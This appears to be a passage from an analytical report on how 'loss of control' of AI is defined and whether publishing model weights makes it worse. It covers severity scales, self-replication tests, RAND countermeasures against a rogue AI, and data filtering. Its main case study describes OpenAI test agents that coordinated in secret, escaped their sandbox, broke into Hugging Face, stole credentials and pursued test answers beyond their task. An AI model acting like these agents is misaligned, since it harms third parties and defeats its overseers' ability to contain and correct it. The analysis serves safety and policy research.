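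Stix and colleagues placed the 12 on a graph with two axes. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping the AI system from doing more and stopping whatever it has already set in motion. They compare interrupting the harm to catching a row of dominoes halfway through its fall, without having to stand the fallen ones up again.

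They measured position on the graph by economic cost. For a cost of $d$ dollars, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{\log_{10} d}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}$$

so that human extinction, which they put at about $550 trillion, scores 100. Each additional ten points multiplies the cost by about 30. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores 71.

Using the graph, they distinguish three degrees:

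| Degree | Harm | Containment | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, below about $1.4 billion | Relatively easy | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible, such as human extinction | Impossible | 4 |

The $1.4 billion threshold, which scores 62, comes from a 2011 US government assessment of threats to the country. The assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of $1 billion or more, and Stix and colleagues adjusted this figure for inflation. They chose the highest threshold in the document. The threshold for earthquakes, floods and attacks on physical infrastructure was $100 million.

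Under one proposal, only the Bounded and Strict degrees count as loss of control, which excludes the deleted database and everything else AI systems had done by November 2025. This avoids raising an alarm every time a chatbot disobeys, and it gives officials a number to work with. But the evidence for it is weaker than the graph suggests.

The main problem is that the two axes aren't measured separately. The scenarios had too little detail about persistence to estimate its cost, so Stix and colleagues used one economic estimate for both axes, as they acknowledge in a note. Every point therefore lies on the diagonal, whether or not severe events are also persistent. The graph can't show that they are, although it appears to.

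They defend the shortcut by citing research showing that blackouts, heatwaves and recessions cost more the longer they last. But this doesn't show that different kinds of events with the same cost are equally hard to stop. An AI trading system could lose $5 billion in two minutes and then obey the first command to stop. A harmless program that nobody can remove from the internet would cost very little. Neither case fits the descriptions of the three degrees, because each description pairs a level of harm with a matching level of difficulty. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* had already allowed for the second case by distinguishing "irreversible" from "catastrophic".

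The threshold also rests on a doubtful inference. Stix and colleagues found no concrete scenario below $1.4 billion and concluded that "loss of control" doesn't cover smaller events. But they had chosen works about the implications of future AI progress, and people who write about those tend to choose large disasters. They also note that most of the works never use the phrase, so the sample is poor evidence of how people use it. They say their boundaries are not exact and invite others to find better measures. Severity and persistence are useful ideas without the graph, if people judge them separately.

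### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best real-world test of these definitions so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The main one was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that ran with fewer safeguards than its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work on their test problems separately, in sealed environments.

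AI agents taking a test left messages for each other on a shared server, got access to the internet and entered other companies' systems. At Hugging Face, they ran their own code on dozens of servers and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. No one had told them to do any of this. They were looking for answers to the test, and many had already found the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the scoring required more.

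OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. The first message appeared on May 12, and an OpenAI team noticed some of the activity later that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop. In early July, the agents overloaded the shared server, so OpenAI rebuilt it, removed their access and resumed the tests. By July 8, the agents were back on the internet and exchanging messages again.

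The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on July 11. According to Dubach, the intrusion lasted about four and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, before anyone at OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. On July 19, another alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests, and the next day it linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion. According to Willison (2026), Hugging Face had already canceled the stolen credentials when OpenAI asked it to.

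Hugging Face and OpenAI therefore regained control of different things. Hugging Face got its own systems back within days, without OpenAI's help. OpenAI began to halt the agents eight days after they first ran code at Hugging Face, and 68 days after the first message. Much of this chronology depends on OpenAI's account. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, which leaves out the early warnings and the final week.

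The incident clearly meets the bill's definition. The agents broke rules, went beyond the scope of their task and got around measures meant to contain them. The clause about unintended goals is harder to apply. Fortune (2026) reported in July that, according to OpenAI, the models acted only to solve the evaluation, which was the goal their operators had set. But OpenAI later described agents that stopped working on their own problems and gathered access for the group, which looks more like a new goal.

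The incident also meets the EU definition if losing the ability to direct a model reliably is enough. It doesn't if people must also lose the ability to shut the model down, because the tests ran on OpenAI's machines and OpenAI could have ended them on any day. Its staff didn't understand what the agents were doing, and on June 27 they chose not to end the tests. The known facts make it doubtful that the incident had a "significant impact" on the EU market.

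The international report's definitions fit this case better than they fit the database, but they still don't apply. Nobody directed the agents for several days, so they were outside anyone's control in a fairly ordinary sense. Arguably, there was also no clear path to regaining control, since OpenAI's first repair failed almost immediately. But that repair was to a server, and OpenAI then restarted the tests. When it finally set out to end them, no agent is known to have prevented it. The response was expensive, because OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run and paused other training. But those costs went mostly towards preventing another incident, and they were far below what the 2026 wording seems to refer to.

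On Stix and colleagues' proposed scale, the incident would probably count as a Deviation, because the known damage appears to be well under $1.4 billion. Dubach notes that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped. But a Deviation is supposed to be easy to contain, and this incident continued after OpenAI first tried to contain it. A single economic estimate can't represent both the incident's modest severity and its considerable persistence.

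Tkeshelashvili and colleagues grade warning signs of loss of control on a scale from 0 to 5. The incident began at level 1, which covers signs that appear only in research settings, and ended with features of level 4, which include measurable harm and several warning signs in a single case. It did not reach level 5, where corrective measures no longer work.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says more capable models could make real loss of control possible. This is a reasonable way to use the phrase "loss of control", but a company has an obvious interest in a definition that excludes its own accident. The definition also determines when control was lost, which Stix and colleagues warn can be hard to pinpoint. Control was never lost under the wording of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but under the bill it was lost by May 12, when one agent left a note asking the others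 for a missing file.

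## How irreversible release and loss of control differ, and how they combine

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the power to decide who has them. People who lose control of an AI system can't get it to do what they want, but they may regain control within the hour. Either can happen without the other:

| | Somebody directs the system | Nobody directs the system |
|---|---|---|
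| **The developer can still keep the weights to itself** | A hosted chatbot answering a shop's customers | OpenAI's agents during the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face |
| **Others have the weights for good** | gpt-oss-120b on a hospital's own server | An agent built on a downloaded model that its operator can no longer stop (hypothetical) |

A system can only move down between the rows, but it can move between the columns in either direction. For example, OpenAI's agents started on test problems the company had set, strayed far from them, and stopped when staff ended the tests.

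The table doesn't show how much harm results. The hospital is in the same cell as people who use downloaded image models to make pictures of child abuse, because in both cases the model does what its operator asks. The remedies also depend on the cell. A developer that has lost control of its own agents needs to notice sooner and halt them. When someone abuses a downloaded model, its publisher can't halt it, so the police and anyone else who can limit the harm have to respond.

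### Four harder cases

Suppose a criminal downloads a model, trains away its refusals and has it write thousands of fraudulent emails. The publisher can't stop him, but he fully controls the model. Calling this a loss of control would suggest the wrong remedy, because only the criminal could use a better stop button.

The case changes if the tool does more than he wanted. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a small program that spread between computers on the early internet. It copied itself far more often than he had intended, and thousands of machines slowed drastically. A friend sent out instructions for stopping it, but the congestion delayed the message. A criminal who sets an AI agent loose could have the same trouble, and he probably won't have tested how to stop it as carefully as a company would.

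Stolen weights are harder to classify. A theft ends the developer's exclusive access even though the developer released nothing. If the thief posts the weights online, the result is the same as publication. If a spy agency steals them, it has good reason not to share them, so the agency and the developer may be the only holders for years. In either case, the thief directs the stolen copy, so the theft isn't a loss of control.

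The exception is theft by the model itself. If an agent copies its own weights off its developer's machines against instructions, the developer loses both control of the agent and exclusive access to the weights. Switching off the original would not stop the copy. Here loss of control causes the irreversible spread, whereas most of the public argument is about whether release causes loss of control.

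Suppose that someone rents a server, sets an agent to trade small amounts of cryptocurrency, and dies. Nobody directs the agent any more, though it still does what its owner asked. The company that owns the server could switch the agent off in a minute but has no reason to look. This probably isn't a loss of control as long as someone can stop the agent so easily. The example shows that the table's right-hand column is too broad. It covers both systems that nobody *is* directing and systems that nobody *can* direct, but only the second kind fits the usual meaning of "loss of control".

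Publishing a model's weights removes one way to stop the abandoned agent. An agent that runs on a hosted model must send the provider a request for every step, so either the provider or the server's owner can stop it, whereas only the server's owner can stop one that runs on downloaded weights. Even if no one intervenes, the agent will stop when the server's rent goes unpaid, unless it earns enough to pay the rent itself.

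An agent that keeps copies of itself running is still under control as long as its operator can stop all of them, although copying makes it harder to interrupt. For example, providers run many copies of their hosted models every day, and criminals have long run botnets, networks of hijacked computers controlled by a distant operator. Once the copies stop responding to anyone's commands, control is lost, and how hard it will be to regain depends largely on how many copies there are and where they are running. If the weights are public, even a complete clean-up may not last, because anyone can download the model and start again.

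### How rules already separate the two

Lawmakers and officials have mostly treated irreversibility and loss of control separately. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes being "difficult or impossible to reverse" in a list of characteristics that can contribute to making a risk systemic, but puts loss of control in a separate list of specific risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that developers must pay particular attention to four risks: loss of control, biological and other weapons, offensive hacking, and harmful manipulation.

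Any of the four could be hard to reverse. An engineered disease might kill people long after the model that helped design it had been switched off, even if that model had always followed its instructions. The Code's phrase describes the effects of a risk once it has come about, whereas Tse and colleagues use the same words about release itself. Releasing a harmless model is just as irreversible as releasing a dangerous one, but it does no lasting damage.

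California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Stix and colleagues note that these include loss of control. A separate item covers people who access, alter or take a model's weights without authorisation. Both items apply only if somebody has died or suffered bodily injury, so the Hugging Face break-in would presumably have met neither.

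Publishing weights is not on the list, since a developer that publishes its own model has authorised everyone to have it. If someone uses a stolen model to help kill a person, the developer may have to report it, but the item on weights would not cover the same killing with a published model. Another item, for harm from a catastrophic risk, might cover it if enough people died. This distinction is defensible because a publisher would often have no way of knowing that anyone had used its model.

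Lawmakers faced the same problem with shutdown in an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It would have required developers of very expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The final text limited this requirement to training, and to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer", which excluded copies on other people's machines. The limit was realistic, since no company can switch off a computer it can't reach, but it meant that nobody would have been required to be able to shut down an ordinary downloaded copy.

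The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) also treats open-weight safety and loss of control as separate priority areas that need largely different work. For open weights, it calls for developers to filter dangerous material out of training data, test what a model can do after hostile retraining, and find ways to trace harmful copies. For loss of control, it calls for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI systems.

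### Whether release makes loss of control worse

Irreversible release and loss of control are separate ideas, but one could still affect the other. Tse and colleagues wrote a framework for Z.AI, which publishes its own models, and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation. They left out loss of control because of a lack of evidence that open release makes it worse.

The omission is limited, because the framework includes loss of control among its red lines, the outcomes that no developer should accept. Under the framework, a developer whose model crosses a red line should suspend its release. Tse and colleagues therefore treat a model that might escape control as too dangerous to publish, but they don't accept that publishing it makes escape more likely than hosting it would.

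Other parts of the framework are hard to reconcile with this. Tse and colleagues warn that well-meaning users can erode a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on harmless data, and that flaws in a popular model, including an ability to evade monitoring after deployment, can spread to the many products other companies build on it. They also list misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers didn't intend) among the sources of harm, and hold that open weights widen every category of source. Together, these points describe a way release could make loss of control worse.

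Tse and colleagues could fairly reply that describing how something could happen isn't evidence that it does. The best-documented incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, involved models whose weights the developer had not released. But documented incidents are a poor guide to which models misbehave. OpenAI had logs, outside reviewers and a victim that went public, whereas a hobbyist whose agent misbehaves at home may tell no one. Tse and colleagues count the developer's loss of visibility among the main problems with open weights, and that loss would also hide the evidence they are waiting for.

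*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, an online essay from early 2025, makes the opposite case. Its author isn't hostile to open models in general and calls open-source software one of humanity's most valuable public goods. The argument begins with an observation about research. Nearly everyone who studies how to keep AI under control assumes that the operator wants to keep it. Publication hands the model to people who may not care, and the rest follows in steps:

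1. Many more people run the model, with widely varying skill and caution.
2. Any of them can remove its safeguards, including those meant to keep it under human direction.
3. Someone will eventually try every use that is possible, however reckless.
4. When a system escapes, no single party can cut it off or repair every copy.
5. If the system is capable enough, one escape anywhere could harm people everywhere.

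The essay's example for the third step is ChaosGPT. In April 2023 an anonymous developer told a primitive AI agent to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. It did no serious damage. This is good evidence that reckless people exist, but it started as misuse, because the agent was pursuing goals the developer had chosen. It would have become a loss of control only if the developer had tried to stop the agent and failed.

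Many of the researchers the author consulted in 2024 were less worried. They expected closed models to stay ahead, so the first signs of trouble would appear inside a laboratory. Developers would then stop publishing, or governments would make them stop, before open models caught up. The essay objects that a company might conceal the warning signs, experts might disagree about what they meant, a single publisher could carry on regardless, and governments had made no commitment to step in.

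Later events support some of these objections more than others. A clear warning came from inside a laboratory in July 2026, and OpenAI published an account of it, although Hugging Face had already disclosed its side. That is roughly what the less worried researchers predicted. But in the same month, more than 70 companies urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, so a warning doesn't automatically lead developers to stop publishing them. There is also probably less time to react now. The essay cited an estimate that open models trailed closed ones by about a year, while Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues now put the gap at 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability.

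The essay overreaches when it claims that one powerful open model creates roughly the same risk of loss of control as if every model in its class were open. The number of people running models and the hardware they have surely affect that risk. Someone with a single rented chip can run far fewer copies of an agent than a company with a data centre, and the largest models won't fit on one chip. Companies and governments can also use well-controlled models to find and counter a badly controlled one. They may fail, but the essay gives no reason to assume that they will.

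The essay quotes Mark Zuckerberg, who argued in 2024 that open models should be safer against unintended harm because many people can examine them. He is partly right, but this scrutiny protects only people who install the corrected version of a model.

### The chance of losing control and the chance of regaining it

Much of this disagreement mixes two quantities. One is the chance that somebody loses control of a system, and the other is the chance that people regain it afterwards. For a single system in a given year,

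$$P(\text{lasting loss}) = P(\text{loss}) \times \bigl(1 - P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{loss})\bigr)$$

With invented numbers, suppose a hosted model has a 2% chance of escaping control in a year, and its provider would recover control 95% of the time. The chance of a lasting loss is then 0.1%. Now suppose the developer publishes the model instead:

| Effect of release | Chance of loss | Chance of recovery | Chance of lasting loss |
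|---|---|---|---|
| None (hosted model) | 2% | 95% | 0.1% |
| Loss becomes twice as likely | 4% | 95% | 0.2% |
| Recovery becomes harder | 2% | 80% | 0.4% |
| Both | 4% | 80% | 0.8% |

A hosted model and a published one that differed only in being harder to recover would have the same number of incidents, but the published one would be four times as likely to cause a lasting loss. Anyone who waits for evidence that release leads to more incidents could therefore miss the larger effect. Evidence about recovery accumulates slowly because only incidents produce it.

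The features of open release act on the two quantities differently.

| Feature of open release | Effect on the chance of losing control | Effect on the chance of regaining it |
|---|---|---|
| More people run the model | Higher, if some of them are careless | Little direct effect |
| Operators can remove safeguards | Higher | Lower, if they also remove monitoring |
| No provider can cut off every copy | Little direct effect | Lower |
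| Outsiders can study the weights | Perhaps lower in later versions | Perhaps higher, since defenders can test the same model |
| Many operators have little hardware | Perhaps lower | Higher, since there are fewer machines to switch off |

The case that release makes recovery harder seems stronger than the case that it makes loss of control more likely. The first depends mainly on publishers having limited power over other people's copies, which both sides accept. The second depends on how careless downstream operators are, and nobody has good figures for that. Hosting a popular model also multiplies operators, and plenty of them run agents carelessly, but unlike users of a downloaded model, they have a provider who might notice a problem.

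Early detection is important because containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices the risk. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) give this warning in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments. They add that open models make detection harder, since people can use and modify them with little oversight.

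People responding to an incident also need to identify its source. In one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack. About a week into the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive were behind it. Attribution emerged as a key need, since a rogue program and a hostile state require different responses. If the agents ran on a hosted model, the provider's records could help identify them. But this advantage is limited, since OpenAI had such records in July and was still slow to identify its own agents.

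### What self-replication adds

The hardest losses of control to reverse would probably involve a system that can copy itself without help. To do this, an AI agent must get its own weights, obtain a computer that can run them, start a working copy there, and keep that copy running when someone tries to remove it. Somani and colleagues mention autonomous replication among the warning signs researchers have already seen in advanced models.

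In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, could often start a separate working copy of themselves when given suitable software and told to do so. The copies ran on the same machine, which makes the task much easier. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the steps of self-copying separately in *RepliBench* (2025). Leading models could do many of them, such as renting computers online, but struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last.

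These results are old for this field, and models of late 2026 can very likely do more. But even running code on other people's servers, as OpenAI's agents did in July, is a long way from installing a large model there and keeping it running while the owners try to remove it.

Publishing a model's weights removes one obstacle to an agent replicating itself. An agent that runs on a published model can download its weights, whereas one that runs on a hosted model must steal them from a company that is trying to protect them. This is a better argument that release worsens loss of control than the essay's general point about the number of operators, because it doesn't depend on how careful people are.

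Another obstacle is that each copy of a capable model needs at least one powerful chip. Most such chips are in data centres, whose owners are likely to notice when someone uses them without paying. Smaller models run on home computers, but they are less capable and so less likely to outwit anyone. This protection will weaken as hardware gets cheaper and small models improve. People may also find ways to get new abilities out of weights published years earlier, so testing a model at release can't establish what it will eventually be able to do.

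The tests measure whether a model can copy itself, not whether it is inclined to. A model that copies itself because a researcher told it to is under the researcher's direction. If a criminal gives the same order, the result is a kind of botnet, which he controls as long as it obeys him. Replication is a loss of control from the start only if the model does it unasked or despite being told not to.

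### Regaining control after an AI has spread

The most extreme case is a rogue AI that has already spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND study, examines three responses that the United States might attempt alone and at short notice.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the resulting electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics that the AI needs. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. To cover a tenth of the Earth's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take

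$$\frac{15{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000} = 150$$

explosions. Even then, a metal-sided building without windows would reduce the field inside it tenfold, and many data centres may be well shielded. The power grids that people depend on would fare worse. Other nuclear powers would also see what looked like a first strike and might respond in kind.

Another option is to shut down the internet. The most practical target may be the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. It relies on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States. If all the servers stopped, most look-ups would probably fail after about a day, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would be more thorough, but there are over 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Either method would at best contain the AI, and people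 would then have to remove it without the internet to coordinate their work.

The remaining option is to use other software against the rogue AI. Vermeer considers programs that would multiply and use up the computing power the AI needs, and "hunter/killer" programs that would find and delete it. A hunter might need as much independence as its target to succeed, and could then become a second system out of control. Its advantage is that its owners could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever computing power it could find.

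Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable and that preventing such a crisis is therefore paramount. That seems right for the extreme situation he describes, but he deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre or splitting up a network. People would try these first against an agent that had reached only a few machines. So the study gives no reason to think that people couldn't regain control of an ordinary downloaded agent.

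His analysis also doesn't depend on whether the rogue AI began as a hosted model or a published one. Once copies are running all over the world on machines the developer doesn't own, the developer can't shut them down in either case. A hosted model's advantage is therefore greatest early on, while the system still runs on its provider's computers and somebody there can end it. Publication removes that opportunity for every copy that runs elsewhere. It also makes the last stage harder, since a hunter program that deleted every running copy of a published model would leave the files on people's disks, and someone could start the model again.

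Gruetzemacher argues for investing now in limits on what an AI system could attack, to prepare for cases in which people could never regain control. For example, a rogue AI would do less harm to a hospital that can work offline, whether or not anyone had published the AI's weights.

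## Whether risks from released weights count as uncontrollable

People who call the risks of open-weight models uncontrollable usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. A risk is controllable only if someone can keep its harm within accepted limits.
2. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw, update or monitor the copies.
3. Nobody else can intervene adequately.
4. So the risk is uncontrollable.

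Premise 1 restates the definition of a controllable risk, and most people on either side could accept it. Premise 2 is largely true, as Microsoft found with WizardLM-2, although some hosting companies will cooperate with a publisher and many users will switch to a better version. Tse and colleagues add that a provider can label everything its hosted model generates as AI-made, but anyone with the weights can run the model without the label.

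The conclusion doesn't follow from premise 2 alone, though many people argue as if it did. A company that sells fertiliser can't get a bag back from a customer or see what he does with it, but governments still keep fertiliser bombs rare by restricting sales and investigating suspicious buyers. Fertiliser is an easier case than released weights, because the buyer uses it up and can't copy it. Irreversible release makes it harder for everyone other than the developer to control the risk. Whether they still can is an empirical question, and premise 3 may be true of one model or harm and false of another.

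The argument also has a gap, because premise 2 concerns only what the developer can do after release. Before release, a developer can withhold the weights or try to build lasting safeguards into them. Either might keep the harm within limits even if nobody could do anything later.

### Safeguards that stay in the weights

Developers usually add safeguards late, by teaching an already capable model to refuse. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods meant to make such safeguards last and found that continued retraining wears away most of the protection.

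A more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when they learn from an enormous collection of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They trained one on the full collection and the others after removing documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons.

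A program searched each document for technical terms from a list. The stricter filter removed any document with at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the main collection. Under the less strict filter, a small AI classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

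O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

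The researchers then retrained the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge. That is useful because honest users often fine-tune models, and such training quickly undid the rival defence in the same experiment.

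The hostile retraining took about 17 hours on two chips, so these results are weak evidence of how filtering would hold up against an attacker with a large budget. The models were small and deliberately less capable than the best models of their size, and the test measured knowledge of facts rather than ability to carry out a project. Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. When the researchers supplied scientific abstracts containing the answers, the filtered models did well on a test of 1,000 questions. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone who can find such a text could read it himself, so the model's help would probably be limited. But none of the defences they tried withstood retraining and supplied text together.

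Later research is encouraging, though it uses even smaller models. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and suppressed it during pretraining, in addition to filtering it out. With a model of a billion weights, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much retraining text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites another experiment, on models of up to 1.8 billion weights, in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models. It would be very good news if this continued at the size of the leading models, but nobody has published such a test. The same paper treats it as an open question whether the findings carry over to models trained on biological sequences instead of text. Developers of those models already rely on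 filtering. Evo 2, for example, was trained without genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants or other complex organisms.

OpenAI's results were less encouraging. In training gpt-oss, the company filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared the model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the halving. The two did about equally well on biology. Since gpt-oss could still learn from the remaining data, this may only show that a mild filter does little. Casper and colleagues conclude from the mixed evidence that results depend heavily on how developers implement the filter. Filtering seems to work best for whole fields of science or engineering and less well for narrow topics or for general tendencies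 such as rudeness. Casper and colleagues leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

Filtering may eventually let a developer limit biological risks before release, at least against attackers with limited resources, but there is no comparable prospect for hacking risks.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests

If safeguards may not last, a developer can ask how much harm a model could do without them. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b remain the most detailed published example. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch. They then altered the model as that attacker might, using OpenAI's own training methods. The altered copies refused almost no requests and kept their general abilities.

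In biology, the strongest copy beat OpenAI's hosted model o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the company's other tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model would significantly help a novice create a known biological threat. On tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, the copy averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model. The copy fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

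The special training made little difference to hacking performance. No model, o3 included, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. On professional-level puzzles, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. They point out that an attacker working on his own machines might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed in somebody else's network probably couldn't.

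Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI assessed its *absolute* risk, meaning whether anyone could push the model to the High level, and its *marginal* risk, which Zhang describes as the degree to which a model increases risks beyond what is already within reach. OpenAI found that on most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. The comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss would add, because OpenAI gave hostile training to gpt-oss but not to the other models.

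Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed something, because their training data were fairly small, their software tools were simple, and they didn't try restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also warn that these tests mostly measure harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities. They didn't test for loss of control, which is the subject of a separate dispute about open models. The only related risk they considered was self-improvement, which they set aside as far from the High level.

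Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, of the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, raise a different objection in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* They argue that OpenAI measured its model against a baseline that kept changing, under rules it had written for itself and without external oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

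Practice has improved somewhat since then. Tse and colleagues now treat worst-case testing as a necessary step before an open-weight release. Z.AI had security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before it published the weights in 2026. But outsiders can't compare that evaluation with OpenAI's unless they know what the partners tried and what they found.

### Means outside the model

Premise 3 is about everyone other than the developer. The most obvious candidates for exercising control are the sites that distribute models, which Tse and colleagues consider the natural place to control access. Hugging Face can check who uploads a model, require users to identify themselves or remove a file, but the sites don't fully use these powers. Özcan and colleagues report that thousands of model versions with their safeguards deliberately removed are openly available on Hugging Face. Conditions of use also tend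 to get lost when somebody modifies and re-uploads a model. Stricter rules would probably have the same mixed effect as Civitai's deletions.

Computing power is another constraint. The largest open-weight models need a lot of hardware and expertise to run or retrain, so Tse and colleagues think the risks from these models are concentrated among well-resourced groups. They distinguish four kinds of user:

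- ordinary users, who take a model and other people's tools as they find them;
- skilled developers, who can make limited changes on a single machine;
- professional teams, who can retrain a model fully;
- organisations with resources comparable to the developer's own.

If a professional team modifies a model and shares the result, an ordinary user needs only enough hardware to run it. A company that rents out the hardware could check the user's identity, but nobody checks the identity of someone who runs the model on a home computer.

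The law can still punish people for what they do with a downloaded model. But the threat of punishment deters foreign intelligence agencies much less than ordinary offenders, and it depends on investigators finding the culprit without a provider's records. Licences are weaker still. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military projects, which Meta's terms prohibited.

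The remaining protection is societal resilience, the capacity of institutions to prevent, absorb and recover from harm without controlling the model. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, lists people who already do this work, such as banks that block transactions, security companies that fix vulnerabilities and laboratories that control the ingredients of dangerous weapons. How well they can cope depends on the harm. A rough assessment for 2026 might look like this:

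| Harm | Who can still limit it | Is premise 3 true? |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Banks, phone companies, police | Probably not, since losses are often limited and sometimes recoverable |
| Attacks on computers | Software makers, security teams using the same models | Less likely for well-protected firms than for an underfunded hospital |
| Sexual images of children | Police, courts, websites | Largely, since the accepted limit is zero and offenders already use open models |
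| An engineered pandemic | DNA suppliers, health agencies, vaccine makers | Unknown, and a single failure could exceed any limit |

Whether a risk counts as controlled depends as much on the limit society accepts as on the defences against it. Society tolerates some fraud, so it can call that risk controlled while thousands of people lose money. The same amount of policing leaves child sexual abuse uncontrolled, because society tolerates none of it.

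Tse and colleagues hold that whether a model is acceptable can depend on how well prepared a society is. This seems right for local harms such as fraud, but published weights reach every country on the same day. A publisher in a country that screens all DNA orders has to consider places that don't, because an epidemic that starts in one of those places won't stay there.

Released weights also strengthen some defenders, as Hugging Face found when it used open models to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. People disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more. Zhang argues that an attacker needs only one successful method while a defender must guard against every method, and he cites an early poll of experts that leans towards attackers having the advantage in the short term. The poll is weak evidence, though probably better than a general principle. But defenders can fix a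 flaw once for millions of machines, if people install the fix.

### What the gap between open and closed models changes

Both the added risk and the time to prepare depend on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the gap at about four months in May 2026. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute found that two open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The gap has probably narrowed. *Beyond the Binary* (2025), an earlier report by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

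The average gap between open-weight models and the best hosted ones hides differences between abilities. Zhang notes that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, was the best model at searching and browsing the web when it came out. The size of the gap also depends partly on what companies choose to release. Brooks complains that American companies have settled on publishing only models that are behind their best hosted ones.

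The gap limits marginal risk in one respect. As long as open models trail, a release usually gives the world no ability that some hosted model didn't already have. But a hosted model's provider can refuse a dangerous request or close an account, so an attacker may gain a lot from an open model that is no more capable. For him, the relevant comparison is with the best open model he already had and whatever he could trick a hosted model into doing. In general,

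$$\text{marginal risk} = E[\text{harm} \mid \text{release}] - E[\text{harm} \mid \text{no release}]$$

where $E$ means the expected amount. The second term is hard to estimate, because nobody knows what attackers would have done without the model or what other developers would have published.

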